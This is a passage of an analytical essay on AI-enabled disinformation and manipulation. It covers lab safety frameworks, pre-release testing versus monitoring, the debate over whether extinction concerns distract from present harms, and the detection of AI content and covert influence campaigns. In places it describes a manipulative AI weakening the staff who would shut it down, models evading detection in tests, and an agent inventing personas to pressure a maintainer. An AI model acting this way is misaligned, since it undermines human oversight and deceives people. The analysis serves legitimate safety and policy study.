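The threshold also applies only to misuse, so it does not cover case C, in which a system acts on its own. Google's framework addresses that danger separately, under a level for models with enough stealth and situational awareness to undermine human control. Separating persuasion by a propagandist from persuasion by a rogue system makes sense if the remedies differ, but a single test of persuasive skill could help assess both risks.

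When a model reaches the manipulation threshold, Google will release it only after an internal body has reviewed a safety case, a reasoned argument that the remaining risk is acceptable. Google also recommends a level of security against theft, because a thief could remove the model's safeguards. For manipulation, it recommends level "2+", introduced in version 3.1. This is the second level of a scale devised by RAND, an American research organisation, with added protection against insiders and well-resourced non-state groups. The government in case A could therefore be a more capable thief than this level is meant to stop.

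Google argues against recommending stricter security because harm from manipulation arrives relatively slowly and society can defend itself against large-scale misuse, so very strict security would slow innovation for too little benefit. This argument is sound for a campaign that takes months and faces journalists and rival parties. But it depends on those defences working well, because individual listeners are poor at noticing when a persuader's claims are false.

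These reasons resemble OpenAI's argument that persuasion needs solutions from society as a whole. OpenAI used that argument to support removing persuasion from its framework, while Google used its version to decide how much protection a persuasive model needs. The advantage of Google's approach is that the company keeps testing and can raise the level of protection if the danger grows. Google recommends the same 2+ security for persuasive models as for models that could help with weapons or cyberattacks, and higher levels only for models that greatly speed up or automate AI research.

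In 2026 Google introduced lower warning levels, called Tracked Capability Levels, for significant harm that falls short of severe. They cover weapons of mass destruction and the undermining of human control, but not manipulation or cyberattacks. A model that could shift opinion in one region but not cause severe harm would therefore not cross any manipulation threshold.

### A legal category without tiers

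On 28 May 2026, OpenAI published a second document to explain how it meets new rules, including an EU code of practice and a Californian law (OpenAI, 2026). The *Frontier Governance Framework* covers four systemic risks: cyber offence, weapons of mass destruction, loss of control and harmful manipulation. OpenAI defines harmful manipulation as the strategic distortion of human behaviour, with influence operations and election interference as examples. The definition also mentions campaigns that undermine democratic processes, so here OpenAI does count damage to self-government.

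Its bar for severe harm is also much lower. The risks it covers include a model materially contributing to more than 50 deaths, or $1 billion in losses, from a single incident. A riot that killed 60 people after a false AI-written rumour could meet that bar, but would fall far short of the thousands of deaths or injuries in the Preparedness Framework. OpenAI now has two definitions of severe harm, one for the law and one for its own decisions, and manipulation appears only in the legal document.

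OpenAI lists manipulation without any tiers, while for each of the other three risks it describes three tiers of ability with examples. A model in the second tier for loss of control, for instance, can reliably avoid detection in a variety of tests and do complex work about as well as an expert. OpenAI writes that its approach to manipulation is "exploratory" because the field is so new, and that it is still in the early stages of working out how to assess the risk.

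The newness of the field does not fully explain this. OpenAI also calls most of its loss-of-control tiers exploratory, but it wrote them down anyway, so outsiders can criticise them and compare new models against them. In 2023 it also published four levels of persuasion. Those levels were flawed, particularly the leap to a "country-wide change agent", but OpenAI could have used them as a draft.

### Testing before release or monitoring after it

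OpenAI's other explanation is that many manipulation risks, such as influence operations, "are best addressed through system level mitigations". It gives the example of monitoring after release rather than testing the model beforehand. This is the most important practical disagreement between the companies, since Google has committed to assessing manipulation before releasing a model.

Much of the evidence on elections supports OpenAI's position. The harm depends on who uses the model, what they use it for and how many people they reach, and a developer learns these things by monitoring its service. The same skill can produce a campaign for vaccination or against it, so a company cannot work out what to forbid from a high score on a persuasion test. If investigators find hundreds of accounts using the model to write posts in the names of invented voters, the company can close those accounts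 without making the model less useful to anyone else.

But a developer cannot monitor an open model that someone runs privately, or recall the copies if the model turns out to be dangerous. The developer loses control once it publishes the model, so it has to test the model first. A developer also cannot monitor or recall a stolen model.

Monitoring also takes time. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) says that, for its own high-risk training and testing, the company aims to issue an alert within 30 minutes of its monitoring system detecting worrying activity. Staff then have another 30 minutes to show that the alarm is false before they are expected to pause the work. This would be fast enough to interrupt an election campaign that lasts for months. But in case B, leaders who believe that missiles are already in the air may have less than half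 an hour, and closing the forger's account would not withdraw the recording.

The argument for waiting is weakest in Case C. A developer's staff use new models before the public does, and they would decide whether to shut one down. A manipulative system could influence them before post-release monitoring began. Monitoring also relies on their judgement, so a sufficiently persuasive system could weaken the safeguard meant to catch it.

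Whether useful tests are possible before release is partly an empirical question, and two companies have tried. Google DeepMind ran the human experiments on Gemini 3 Pro described earlier. Anthropic tested Claude Mythos Preview differently. *Agentic Influence Campaigns*, a summary of that test, describes a simulated social media platform on which the model had to run a whole campaign despite moderators and opponents who argued back. In one scenario, it had to create a fake grassroots movement to suppress voting. Anthropic used a version of the model with less training to refuse harmful requests, so that refusals would not hide what it could do.

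Such a simulation can show whether a model removes the need for a building full of paid propagandists, but not whether real voters would stay at home, because the platform and its users are artificial. Google's experiments measure effects on real people but not the ability to organise a campaign. Each test covers part of case A, and a company could run both before release and use the results to decide how closely to monitor the model afterwards.

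OpenAI already combines the two methods for cybersecurity. It tests for hacking ability in advance and watches for misuse later, even though the damage from a hacking tool, as with persuasion, depends on who uses it and how well the victims defend themselves. The anonymous researcher's argument that persuasion is more ambiguous is a reason to interpret persuasion test results more cautiously, but not much of a reason to skip the tests.

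### Revisions since

When OpenAI removed persuasion from its framework in April 2025, Mowshowitz noted that similar frameworks at other laboratories did not include it either. Google changed its position that September. Anthropic's simulation shows that a company can test for influence campaigns whether or not its framework sets a threshold for them.

OpenAI's position may change too. On 18 August 2026 the company announced that it was rewriting the Preparedness Framework because its models were approaching or reaching the critical thresholds. In the announcement, it described plans for stronger monitoring, alignment and security but did not mention persuasion. It still used the existing framework when it classified Astra two weeks later.

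OpenAI has meanwhile revised the Model Spec, one of the places it had moved persuasion to. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, reports that the new version is built around five values, including honesty and support for human agency. A new section tells models to support human oversight and shutdown attempts, and to disclose any disagreement with such decisions. A model that followed this instruction would not manipulate the officials in case C, though it could still tell them it thought they were making a mistake. But the Model Spec describes how OpenAI wants its models to behave, and the company would have to test a model to find out whether it behaves that way.

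## Whether concern about one problem crowds out the other

OpenAI keeps its list of tracked dangers short so that the worst ones get the attention they deserve. Critics of the debate about extinction also treat attention as scarce, but they think speculation about future catastrophes takes time and money away from harms that AI already causes, including disinformation. Some people who work on catastrophic risks worry instead that disputes over fake content and biased chatbots make politicians less willing to take severe dangers seriously.

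### The distraction argument

The argument has four premises:

1. Governments, funders, researchers and journalists have limited time and money for the risks of AI.
2. Talk of extinction takes up a share of that time and money.
3. Without such talk, much of that share would go to present harms such as disinformation.
4. The present harms deserve it more.

Hardly anyone disputes that time and money are limited. People disagree about where they would otherwise go, and about how likely extinction is.

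*The Illusion Of AI's Existential Risk*, a July 2023 essay in the magazine Noema by Richards, Agüera y Arcas and colleagues, points out that governments pass only so many laws a year and that academics cannot study every danger at once. People also take cues from one another about what to pay attention to, so they tend to focus on the same subject. The essay lists disinformation and manipulation among the problems that could get less attention as a result.

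Richards and colleagues also claimed that giving priority to existential risk may weaken work on known harms, but that the converse is not true. Part of their argument is that work on present harms also blocks routes to catastrophe. For example, if people learn to resist AI-written scams, a future system will find it harder to talk them into deploying weapons on its behalf. Such resistance would be little help to the officials in case C.

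The essay does not call for an end to research on existential risk. One example it gives of research with immediate benefits is detecting manipulation that no engineer intended. The agent that invented several people to pressure a software maintainer in July 2026 engaged in this kind of manipulation. A grant to study such behaviour would be hard to assign to either camp.

The fourth premise depends on the size of the risk. Richards and colleagues called extinction by a rogue AI "extremely unlikely", while Paul Christiano fears an AI takeover within a few years. If Christiano is right, it makes sense to move money towards preventing one, even if work on disinformation suffers.

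Alex Hanna and Emily Bender argued in Scientific American in 2023 that corporate AI laboratories use pseudoscientific reports to misdirect regulators towards imaginary scenarios. *How could the United Nations Global Digital Compact prevent cultural imposition* recounts a House of Lords warning that exaggerated fears for human existence must not distract policymakers from more immediate problems, including disinformation.

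AlgorithmWatch, a European group that campaigns for accountability in the use of algorithms, takes long-term risks seriously but opposes focusing only on human-level AI, according to Loi, Müller and Spielkamp (2025) in *Focus Attention on Accountability for AI*. They accept that work on present harms and research on long-term safety could in theory inform each other. Their main objection is to longtermism, the view that effects on the far future should dominate decisions.

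Invented numbers can illustrate the arithmetic that Loi and colleagues object to. Suppose a research programme lowers the chance of extinction by 0.01 percentage points. Counting only the 8 billion people now alive, it saves 800,000 lives on average. Counting a quadrillion possible future people, it saves 100 billion, which no campaign against election lies could match. Loi and colleagues say that this kind of arithmetic hides how speculative the probabilities are and leaves no room for rights and dignity. But someone who fears that AI will kill people now living doesn't need to count future people, so the objection doesn't apply to much of the concern about catastrophe.

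Loi and colleagues also point to funding, including $336 million that Open Philanthropy directed to AI safety research focused on alignment. This supports the distraction argument only if some of the money would otherwise have gone to present harms, such as the election misinformation that AlgorithmWatch studies. Loi and colleagues add that longtermists neglect slower dangers, in which violations of rights weaken democracy until societies can no longer coordinate against existential threats. Kasirzadeh tries to reconcile the camps with an accumulative hypothesis that takes such dangers into account.

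### The reverse worry

The Future of Life Institute's open letter raised both propaganda and loss of control, but a year later its executive director, Anthony Aguirre, wanted people to discuss such subjects separately. "If you're talking about deepfakes, talk about deepfakes," he told Albergotti (2024) in *The risks of expanding the definition of 'AI safety'*, published by the news site Semafor.

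Eliezer Yudkowsky, who has warned of extinction from AI for more than a decade, told Albergotti that different problems need different names. He also guessed that researchers who study bias were broadening the word "safety" to stop efforts to prevent extinction, but gave no evidence of this motive. Albergotti worried that people trying to prevent bioweapons, who need support from all parties, could lose it if voters associate them with decisions about what a chatbot may say.

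Axios' *AI safety becomes a partisan battlefield* (2024) describes an effort led by Elon Musk to redefine AI safety as the removal of limits on AI speech. David Krueger, a founding research director at AISI, writes in *"Alignment" and "Safety", part one* that the Trump administration and technology interests later conflated AI safety with "wokeness" to dismiss concerns about unemployment, killer robots and extinction. Krueger is unsure how well this worked. The breadth of the term "AI safety" made researchers worried about extinction a political target, but it had earlier helped them win acceptance. Krueger recalls that they adopted the term themselves around 2015, partly to make their field respectable by including problems such as self-driving car crashes.

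But a broad agenda need not be partisan. Alondra Nelson, who led work on the White House's Blueprint for an AI Bill of Rights, replied in Albergotti's article that issues such as fraud against elderly people have some support in both American parties. Politicians disagree much more about which political posts are false, so the reverse worry applies mainly to case A. Neither party has much to gain from a forged order in a nuclear crisis, so people could campaign against case B without taking sides.

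Credibility is another concern. *AI Safety Can't Afford a Second Cause* imagines an astronomer who warns that an asteroid has a 50% chance of hitting Earth and then posts constantly about zoning reform. Her audience would start to doubt the asteroid was real. The comparison fits disinformation poorly because zoning has no connection with asteroids, while anyone who explains how an AI system might avoid a shutdown has to discuss deception and persuasion.

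### The Zurich experiments

*Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (Hoes and Gilardi, 2025) reports three online experiments on whether reading about extinction makes people care less about present harms. The two University of Zurich political scientists ran the experiments with 10,800 people between February and June 2024. The first recruited 3,000 Americans, the second 1,500 Americans and 1,500 Britons, and the third 4,800 Americans.

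Each participant in the treatment groups read five headlines with short introductions. One group read only about existential risks, another only about immediate risks, and a third only about AI's benefits, while a control group read no headlines. Hoes and Gilardi had ChatGPT rewrite real news items in the style of the New York Times so that differences in writing style would not affect the answers.

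Participants then rated how capable AI was of causing each kind of harm, how likely the harm was within ten years, and how large its impact would be. The table gives the effect of the existential headlines on these ratings, in points.

| Rating | Study 1 | Study 2 | Study 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Capability to cause existential harm (1–5) | +0.28* | – | +0.25* |
| Capability to cause existential harm (1–10) | – | – | +0.31 |
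| Capability to cause immediate harm (1–5) | +0.18* | – | +0.12 |
| Capability to cause immediate harm (1–10) | – | – | +0.14 |
| Likelihood of immediate harm (1–10) | – | +0.36 | +0.07 |
| Impact of immediate harm (1–10) | – | −0.42 | +0.11 |

The asterisks mark effects that remained statistically significant after correcting for multiple hypothesis tests, which makes chance findings less likely. The headlines made people think AI was more capable of causing an existential catastrophe, and in the first study they also raised concern about immediate harms. People in all groups considered immediate harms more likely than existential ones.

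One result does point towards distraction. In the second study, people who had read about extinction rated the impact of immediate harms 0.42 points lower, a difference that narrowly missed significance after the correction (p = 0.051). The drop did not recur in the larger third study, where the estimated effect was slightly positive. Hoes and Gilardi therefore report no *consistent* evidence of distraction, a more cautious claim than their title makes.

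The experiments tested immediate harms as a group, so an effect on concern about disinformation alone could have gone unnoticed. They also don't settle whether concern about immediate harms crowds out concern about existential risk. One group read only about immediate harms, but the regressions the paper discusses cover only the effects of the existential headlines.

### From public worry to budgets and laws

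A participant can rate both dangers nine out of ten, but a parliament with time for only one AI bill this year has to choose. Even a small change in the order of priorities could decide which bill goes forward, although the public remained worried about both problems. Concern about one problem could also help the other. If a government doubles its budget for AI risks because it is worried about extinction, work on disinformation might gain money even as its share of the budget falls.

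The people who set budgets also differ from the participants, who read five headlines. A minister may hear about extinction from scientists and company heads for months. Hoes and Gilardi did measure some outcomes closer to a real choice, such as how people ranked the risks and whether they supported AI policies, but they based their test of distraction on the three ratings. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models*, a 2026 review, likewise concludes that their result is evidence against distraction in individuals but does not show what happens to funding and regulatory attention.

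Grunewald (2023), in *Attention on AI X-Risk Likely Hasn't Distracted from Current Harms from AI*, looked for evidence about institutions. He published the analysis on 21 December 2023 on the Effective Altruism Forum, a site for people who try to work out how to do the most good, many of whom give priority to existential risk. It compares the months before and after the spring of 2023, when extinction became a major topic in the news, and has five strands:

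- **Policy.** President Biden's executive order of October 2023 covered fraud, deception, bias and job losses. Members of Congress introduced bills on deepfakes and electoral interference. The Bletchley summit gave most of its sessions on risk to subjects related to existential danger, which Grunewald counts as some evidence of crowding out.
- **Searches.** Google searches for most critics and organisations concerned with present harms held steady or rose. In a statistical model, interest in existential risk had little clear effect on most other topics, though it went with fewer searches for copyright and more for the Algorithmic Justice League, a group that campaigns against biased AI.
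- **Followers.** Prominent critics gained followers on Twitter at least as fast as before.
- **Funding.** In August 2023 the Ford Foundation gave the Algorithmic Justice League $1.33 million over three years, compared with $570,000 over five years in 2021. That November, ten foundations promised more than $200 million for work on present harms.
- **Environmentalism.** Concern about climate change does not seem to have stopped rich countries from reducing air pollution, but Grunewald found this parallel inconclusive.

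Grunewald calls each strand of evidence weak on its own. The search model assumes that no hidden factor drove interest in both subjects, which he admits is untrue, and grants can take longer than a few months to reflect a change in priorities. He also disclosed that he worked in AI governance and was closer to the camp concerned with existential risk. The searches did not include disinformation, so they provide little evidence on this question. All the data are now three years old.

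Growth in both fields is also compatible with crowding out. ChatGPT increased interest in every aspect of AI, and work on present harms might have grown even faster without the debate about extinction.

*Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* (Swoboda, Uuk and colleagues, 2025) defends the debate about existential risk by pointing to the same common cause, ChatGPT. Critics say that talk of extinction attracts investment by making AI sound powerful. Funding for generative AI did rise nearly eightfold in a year, to $25.2 billion, but Swoboda and colleagues think ChatGPT explains both the investment and the fear. They also note that in 2024 California's governor, Gavin Newsom, signed several bills on deepfakes and other fake content but vetoed one on catastrophic risk. They consider the distraction argument largely unsupported, though they accept that some trade-offs exist.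 Their paper doesn't independently confirm Grunewald's, since it relies partly on his data, and Uuk works for the Future of Life Institute.

Grunewald came to think that the dispute over whether one problem distracts from the other mattered less than the size of the risks. If people agreed on how likely extinction was and how much damage disinformation did, they would have little reason to argue about distraction.

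### How experts rank the risks

A more recent study shows that specialists are far from agreeing. In *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, Saeri, Graham and colleagues (2026) asked 272 experts from 37 countries to assess 24 risks. They used the Delphi method, in which experts answer anonymously, see the group's answers and reasons, and may then revise their own. The three rounds ran from September to November 2025, and 214 experts completed all of them.

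For each risk they said they knew about, the experts divided 100 points among five levels of harm, according to how likely they thought each level was by 2030. The top level, "catastrophic", included outcomes such as more than a million deaths, more than $100 billion in financial losses or a worldwide collapse of democracy. These are the five risks with the highest average severity if governments and companies take no further measures.

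| Risk | Average severity (1–5) | Chance of catastrophe by 2030 | Uncertainty range |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dangerous capabilities | 3.49 | 21.5% | 16.9–26.4% |
| Competitive dynamics | 3.49 | 16.6% | 12.0–21.6% |
| Weapons and cyberattacks | 3.49 | 21.0% | 15.1–27.5% |
| Power centralisation | 3.47 | 18.0% | 12.1–24.8% |
| False information | 3.44 | 12.8% | 8.9–18.1% |

False information comes close to the other risks in average severity, but the experts thought it less likely to cause a catastrophe. They also thought cost-effective measures would bring its chance of catastrophe down to between 5% and 10%. For dangerous capabilities and for weapons and cyberattacks, the chance would remain at 12%.

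The label "false information" is misleading here because it covers falsehoods that AI systems spread inadvertently, such as a chatbot's mistaken medical advice. The study put deliberate campaigns like case A in a separate category, "disinformation and influence", and the loss of any shared sense of reality in another. Manipulation by an AI system, as in case C, belongs under dangerous capabilities, which include deception and persuasion. The experts did not always keep to these categories. One justified a high rating for false information by citing the cost of scams, which had their own category.

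Saeri and colleagues also asked every expert to choose up to three top concerns from the whole list. Weapons and cyberattacks were chosen by 26.8%, power centralisation by 23.5%, disinformation and influence by 22.1%, and loss of consensus reality and dangerous capabilities by 21.6% each. Random choices would have given each risk at most 12.5%. Unlike the Zurich ratings, this question made experts choose between risks, and they chose deliberate disinformation about as often as dangerous capabilities.

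The percentages are the experts' beliefs, not tested forecasts. The experts gave 18 of the 24 risks at least a 10% chance of causing a catastrophe within five years, and Saeri and colleagues warn that people who volunteer for such a survey may be unusually worried. Different people also rated different risks, with 71 assessing false information and 120 assessing dangerous capabilities. The survey did not cover what reducing each risk would cost. A funder cannot tell from the ranking whether the next million dollars would do more good against disinformation or against dangerous capabilities.

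### Joint or separate campaigns

The case for working together is strongest where both sides want the same thing. An essay in Time recommends independent audits of AI laboratories. Such audits have already exposed bias in facial recognition, and they might also catch a system that was undermining human control. *What Is AI Safety?* (2025) goes further and argues for a single field in which research on misinformation is continuous with research on catastrophic risk. In *Big Bang, Low Bar* (2023), the philosopher Huw Price asks why not care about both kinds of risk and the connections between them, and warns that too much specialisation is inefficient.

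Case B illustrates Price's point. A foundation that funds fact-checkers may consider a forged order in a nuclear crisis a military matter, while one that funds alignment research may think it has nothing to do with rogue AI. If each funder kept to its own field, there might be no funding for work on the case where disinformation could contribute to a catastrophe most quickly.

Separate campaigns make more sense where the two groups need different allies. A group that wants platforms to remove false election posts will make enemies in at least one party, and a group that wants limits on the most powerful models may need that party's votes. The two groups also compete for authority. If a ministry gives its only AI adviser post to a bioweapons specialist who thinks fears of fake news are overblown, campaigners against disinformation lose influence even if their budgets stay the same.

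Grant records could show whether money moves from one cause to the other. Researchers could compare foundations that began funding work on existential risk with similar foundations that did not. If the first group's annual grants for work on disinformation rose from $10 million to $12 million, while the second group's rose from $10 million to $15 million, the $3 million difference would suggest crowding out, even though both groups increased their spending.

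Similar comparisons are possible for policy. *Worldwide AI ethics*, a review of 200 AI guidelines, classified each document by whether it dealt with short-term problems, long-term problems or both. If researchers repeated this every year and counted the hours that legislative committees spent on each kind of problem, they could see whether attention to one displaced attention to the other.

An experiment could test joint advocacy. Researchers would randomly assign potential donors to receive an appeal about deepfakes, an appeal about loss of control or one that combined the two, and then ask them to divide a fixed sum between the causes and anything else they wanted to support. If the combined appeal raised more for both causes than the separate appeals did, campaigners would have a good reason to work together. Running the same test with legislators' staff and foundation officers would show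 whether the people who set priorities respond as the public does.

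## Detecting AI-made content and covert campaigns

Detection is an obvious candidate for a donor who wants to fund work that helps with both problems, but it covers three separate jobs. In case A, software could detect that a language model wrote the posts, a social media platform could notice that the accounts publishing them act together, and the company that runs the model could notice what its customer is using it for.

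Detecting AI-made content and detecting covert campaigns require different evidence, and one can succeed where the other is useless. If the government in case A paid students to write its posts, there would be no AI text to find, but the fake accounts would still act together, which could reveal the campaign. If a pensioner uses a chatbot to polish an honest letter to a newspaper, software may correctly detect AI text even though there is no campaign.

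### How well classifiers recognise AI content

A content classifier examines only the text, image, sound or video itself, unlike watermarks and signed metadata, which the software that makes the content has to add. Most classifiers work in four steps:

1. **Training.** Developers give a model many examples labelled as human or AI-made, and it learns which patterns go with each label.
2. **Scoring.** The classifier gives each new item a score, often between 0 and 1, for how closely it resembles AI output.
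3. **Decision.** The operator chooses a threshold, such as 0.5, above which an item counts as AI-made. A lower threshold catches more AI content but also flags more human work.
4. **Response.** A platform might label a flagged item, show it to fewer people or send it to a human reviewer.

Detection now works very well on long English texts. *Frontier models need only one text* (Desai, Bölöni-Turgut and colleagues, 2026) tested it on 36,427 documents from 24 public collections, averaging about 750 words each. The commercial detector Pangram 4.1 and Google's general-purpose model Gemini 4 Carbon each caught 97% of the entirely AI-written texts. Among 9,687 human texts, Gemini wrongly flagged one and Pangram none. Gemini had no special training for the task and just answered a question about each document. One of the researchers works for Pangram and another for Google DeepMind. On a smaller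 sample, the best models were only 77% to 81% accurate when a person had supplied the ideas and AI had written or edited the wording, but the test counted even very light editing as AI writing.

The posts in case A would be much shorter. In *CrisisFake*, Zhou and Zhan (2026) adapted a small open model to write social media posts about disasters, then tested 14 detector set-ups on them. Depending on the set-up, the detector rated a random AI post as more likely to be AI-made than a random human post between 40% and 52% of the time, while guessing would achieve 50%. With the threshold set to keep false alarms rare, the best set-up caught 3.6% of the AI posts. Retraining one detector on disaster posts helped, but much of the improvement came from surface features such as hashtags and punctuation, which a propagandist could easily change.

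Detectors can also fail badly in languages other than English. According to *Unchecked or Falsely Accused?* (2026), one publicly available detector flagged 81.4% of human-written passages in Kazakh as AI-made. At that rate, a platform that used it to remove AI-made posts would also remove most human-written posts in Kazakh.

Image classifiers have trouble with new generators because each generator leaves different traces. *Generalizable AI-Generated Image Detection with Embedding-Space Explanations* (2026) reports that the detector B-Free was 98.9% accurate on images from early versions of Stable Diffusion, but 72.1% on images from OpenAI's GPT-Image-2 and 60.2% on those from GPT-Image-1.5. Compression and screenshots can also weaken the traces.

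Fakes that have circulated are harder still to detect. For *WildAIGC-Bench*, Yu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) collected 600 AI-made or AI-edited images, many of which had accompanied misleading claims, and 638 genuine photographs of similar subjects. Ten specialised image detectors caught an average of 27.6% of the fakes and wrongly flagged 11.6% of the photographs. Some of the fakes differ from a real photograph in only one detail, such as an image from which someone had removed two parked vehicles to make it look as if a fire hazard was gone.

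General-purpose models did better. The best, Gemini 3.8 Flash, caught 60% of the fakes and wrongly flagged under 2% of the real photographs. These models did better partly because they can draw on information about the world. Kimi K3 rejected a picture of the Hollywood sign on fire, citing the odd shape of the letters and the fact that the sign had survived the wildfire. Information about past events would help less with a forgery of something said to have happened ten minutes ago.

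*Spherical Multi-Prototype Learning for Generalizable AI-Generated Image Detection* (2026) presents more encouraging results. Its detector was 95% to 98% accurate on images gathered online, where most rivals scored 46% to 75%. But a good score on one collection of images is weak evidence of how a detector will do on another. Yu and colleagues built a detector that averaged 95% on eight earlier collections but 61% on their own.

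Audio detectors also do worse on new material than on familiar material. *Neural Defend Ranks #1 in Global Audio Deepfake Detection Benchmark* (2026), a paper from a company that sells such a system, cites a public leaderboard on which 13 systems had passed 95% by October 2026. Yet *Tracing and Relearning Detection Evidence in Text-to-Speech Systems* (2026) found that updating a speech generator made existing detectors less accurate. Retraining a detector on the new output restored much of the lost accuracy, so the fake speech still contained detectable traces, but detectors are weaker until they have learned them.

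People are worse than the best software at detecting fake speech, and they are becoming more suspicious of real voices. *Eroding Trust in Real Speech* (2026) found that 1,768 listeners recognised 71.2% of fake recordings, about the same as in 2021, but accuracy on genuine speech had fallen from 72.7% to 64.1%. In case B, officials could therefore doubt a real denial as well as believe a forged order.

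Video detectors can do well on standard tests. One described in *VICA* (2026) averaged 93.5% across 20 open generators, on a measure where guessing scores 50%. *Can We Defend Against AI-Generated Video Attacks on Real-World Crisis Events?* (2026) tested seven older detectors on fake videos of crises, and they did much worse. When set to wrongly flag 5% of real videos, they flagged a similar share of the fakes, on average 6.0% to 7.5% of those from open generators and 2.8% to 6.4% of those from closed ones.

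### How much a flag proves

Even a fairly accurate detector can be wrong about most of the posts it flags. Suppose a platform checks 1,000,000 posts, of which 1% are AI-made, and its detector catches 95% of the AI-made posts but wrongly flags 2% of the human ones. It would flag 9,500 AI-made posts and 19,800 human ones, so about 68% of its flags would be wrong.

| Invented example | AI-made | Human-made | Total |
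|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 9,500 | 19,800 | 29,300 |
| Not flagged | 500 | 970,200 | 970,700 |
| Total | 10,000 | 990,000 | 1,000,000 |

Only 9,500 of the 29,300 flags, or about 32%, are correct. False alarms outnumber correct flags because there are 99 human posts for every AI-made one.

The share of flags that are correct depends heavily on the false-alarm rate. If the detector performed as well on posts as Gemini 4 Carbon did on long English documents, catching 97% of AI-made text and wrongly flagging 0.01% of human text, it would produce 9,700 correct flags and 99 false ones, so 99% would be correct. The share also depends on how many of the posts are AI-made. If 24% were, about 94% of the original detector's flags would be correct.

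Visokay, Pan and colleagues (2026) estimated in *The uneven rise of AI-generated web content* that about 24% of the pages that automated crawlers could reach in August 2026 contained text that AI had generated or edited. Because detectors make mistakes, the researchers estimated the rate of false alarms from flags on pages saved before 2022, which contain almost no AI text, and corrected for it. A journalist who reports that "a detector flagged 3% of posts" without such a correction may be reporting mostly errors.

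Case B involves a single item, so officials have to consider how much one test should change their minds. Suppose they think a video is equally likely to be real or fake, and then a detector classifies it as real. If the detector catches 95% of fakes and wrongly flags 5% of real videos, the chance that the video is fake drops to 5%, which is still a serious risk in a decision about war. If it caught only 6% of fakes, as in the crisis-video test, the chance would still be 49.7%.

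Correctly flagging content as AI-made does not show whether it is true. Zhou and Zhan give the example of a disaster victim who uses AI to translate a call for help or correct its grammar. If rescuers ignored every message that looked AI-made, they might leave that person behind. Much of the AI text on the web is probably just as harmless. Visokay and colleagues found it most often on the least connected sites, which include those of hair salons, dog walkers and other small businesses.

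A real photograph with the wrong date can support a false story. Even a perfect AI detector would not have flagged the old camera footage that circulated during the fighting between India and Pakistan.

### Accounts that act together

A platform can look for a campaign without judging whether any post is true or AI-made. It starts with records of behaviour, such as when accounts were created, when they post and which links they share, and uses software to measure how similar the accounts are. *How malicious AI swarms can threaten democracy* (Schroeder, Cha and colleagues, 2025) explains that accounts whose activity is too similar are unlikely to be independent. Investigators can check for an innocent explanation, such as a fan club. If they find none, the platform can remove the whole network, including accounts whose own posts look harmless.

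In a campaign described in Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026), several supposedly independent news sites revealed their coordination by publishing almost identical articles about the conflict between Rwanda and the Democratic Republic of Congo within three minutes of each other on 11 September 2025.

A rough calculation shows why that is suspicious. If five independent sites each published one article on the conflict at a random minute of the day, the chance of all five appearing within three minutes would be about 5 × (3/1,440)⁴, or one in ten billion. Close timing alone proves little, because real newsrooms react to the same events, but they don't normally publish nearly the same text under different reporters' names.

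The network's sites, about 70 in all, were registered from France within ten weeks and hosted on shared infrastructure. Anthropic's investigators linked them to a single account on its Claude model and traced the operation to a French advertising agency, which seemed to serve paying clients rather than one cause. The agency used Claude to write new articles and rewrite real ones, sometimes slanting the same story in opposite political directions for different audiences.

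The sites published at least 8,913 articles in about 20 languages, and more than 250 fake accounts on X commented on them. Most of the articles drew little response. Anthropic placed the operation in Category Two of the six-level Breakout Scale, which researchers use to describe how far a campaign spreads, because it found no sign that the material had spread beyond the network's own sites and accounts. The company says it acted before the operation could build an audience, but the sites had already published thousands of articles, so a lack of interest may explain the limited spread just as well.

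### What model providers can see

A social media company usually sees a campaign once the posts are circulating. The company that runs the AI model can see it earlier, while the operators are choosing targets and drafting material.

An AI company's automated systems search customers' activity for warning signs, such as repeated requests for batches of 50 posts meant to sound like spontaneous comments from ordinary Kenyans. Investigators link related accounts and search for the published text online. If they confirm their suspicion, the company bans the accounts, warns platforms and other AI companies, and updates its detection systems to recognise the same methods. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (2025) describes an approach focused on patterns of behaviour rather than isolated exchanges. This is sensible because a single request for a post praising a minister could come from a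 sincere supporter.

Anthropic's 2026 report covers nine influence operations, seven of which the company found through its own detection systems and investigations and two after outside tips. The Kenyan case began with a tip from OpenAI, which had noticed related activity on its own service. Anthropic found no sign that this campaign had reached real people outside a small circle of fake accounts and local influencers.

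A small clue can lead investigators to a much larger operation. OpenAI's *Disrupting a new covert influence campaign from Russia* (2026) describes how an investigation of AI-written social media posts led to the "International Burke Institute", a supposed research body in Israel that ranked countries by "sovereignty" and flattered Russia. ChatGPT wrote the posts but not the articles on the institute's website. Of the 36 articles OpenAI checked, 34 were copied from elsewhere, some under the wrong author's name. A content classifier might have passed most of the website, since much of it was real academic writing.

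Typical posts for the institute got few views, although related Telegram channels had about 10,000 to 20,000 followers each. OpenAI put the campaign at the lower end of Category Three, meaning it ran on several platforms and showed some signs of reaching real audiences. A Russian operation in the Central African Republic reached Category Four, but it had a radio station that broadcast its material daily. This supports the view of Simon and colleagues that distributing propaganda is a bigger constraint than writing it.

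These reports cannot show what share of campaigns the companies catch, because undetected campaigns are not in them. Operators also try to avoid detection. One man in Bangladesh rotated through 29 Claude accounts while producing false news. According to OpenAI's *June 2026 Threat Report* (2026), users probably based in China asked ChatGPT for code to automate logins across several platforms. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (2026) reports that others divide their work between AI companies, so that each company sees only part of it.

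Text analysis could help a platform that finds a covert campaign learn which AI company to warn. In tests by Desai and colleagues, two leading models correctly named the company behind 98% of texts from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google models. For texts from eight other developers, accuracy was at most 35%.

The same ability threatens honest people who write anonymously. Desai and colleagues found that Claude Fable 5.2, given only the text, could name who wrote 55% of about 15,000 anonymous reviews of scientific papers. A government could use this method to look for foreign propagandists or its own dissidents.

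### Why AI swarms are harder to spot

Coordinated accounts are easiest to detect when they repeat each other, and AI lets them coordinate without repetition. Schroeder and colleagues use the term "malicious AI swarm" for a group of AI-controlled accounts that keep stable identities and memories, pursue a shared goal while varying what they write, and adapt to people's reactions in real time. A swarm needs little human supervision and can work across several platforms. Schroeder's colleagues on the paper include Nick Bostrom, a philosopher known for his work on existential risk, and the journalist Maria Ressa.

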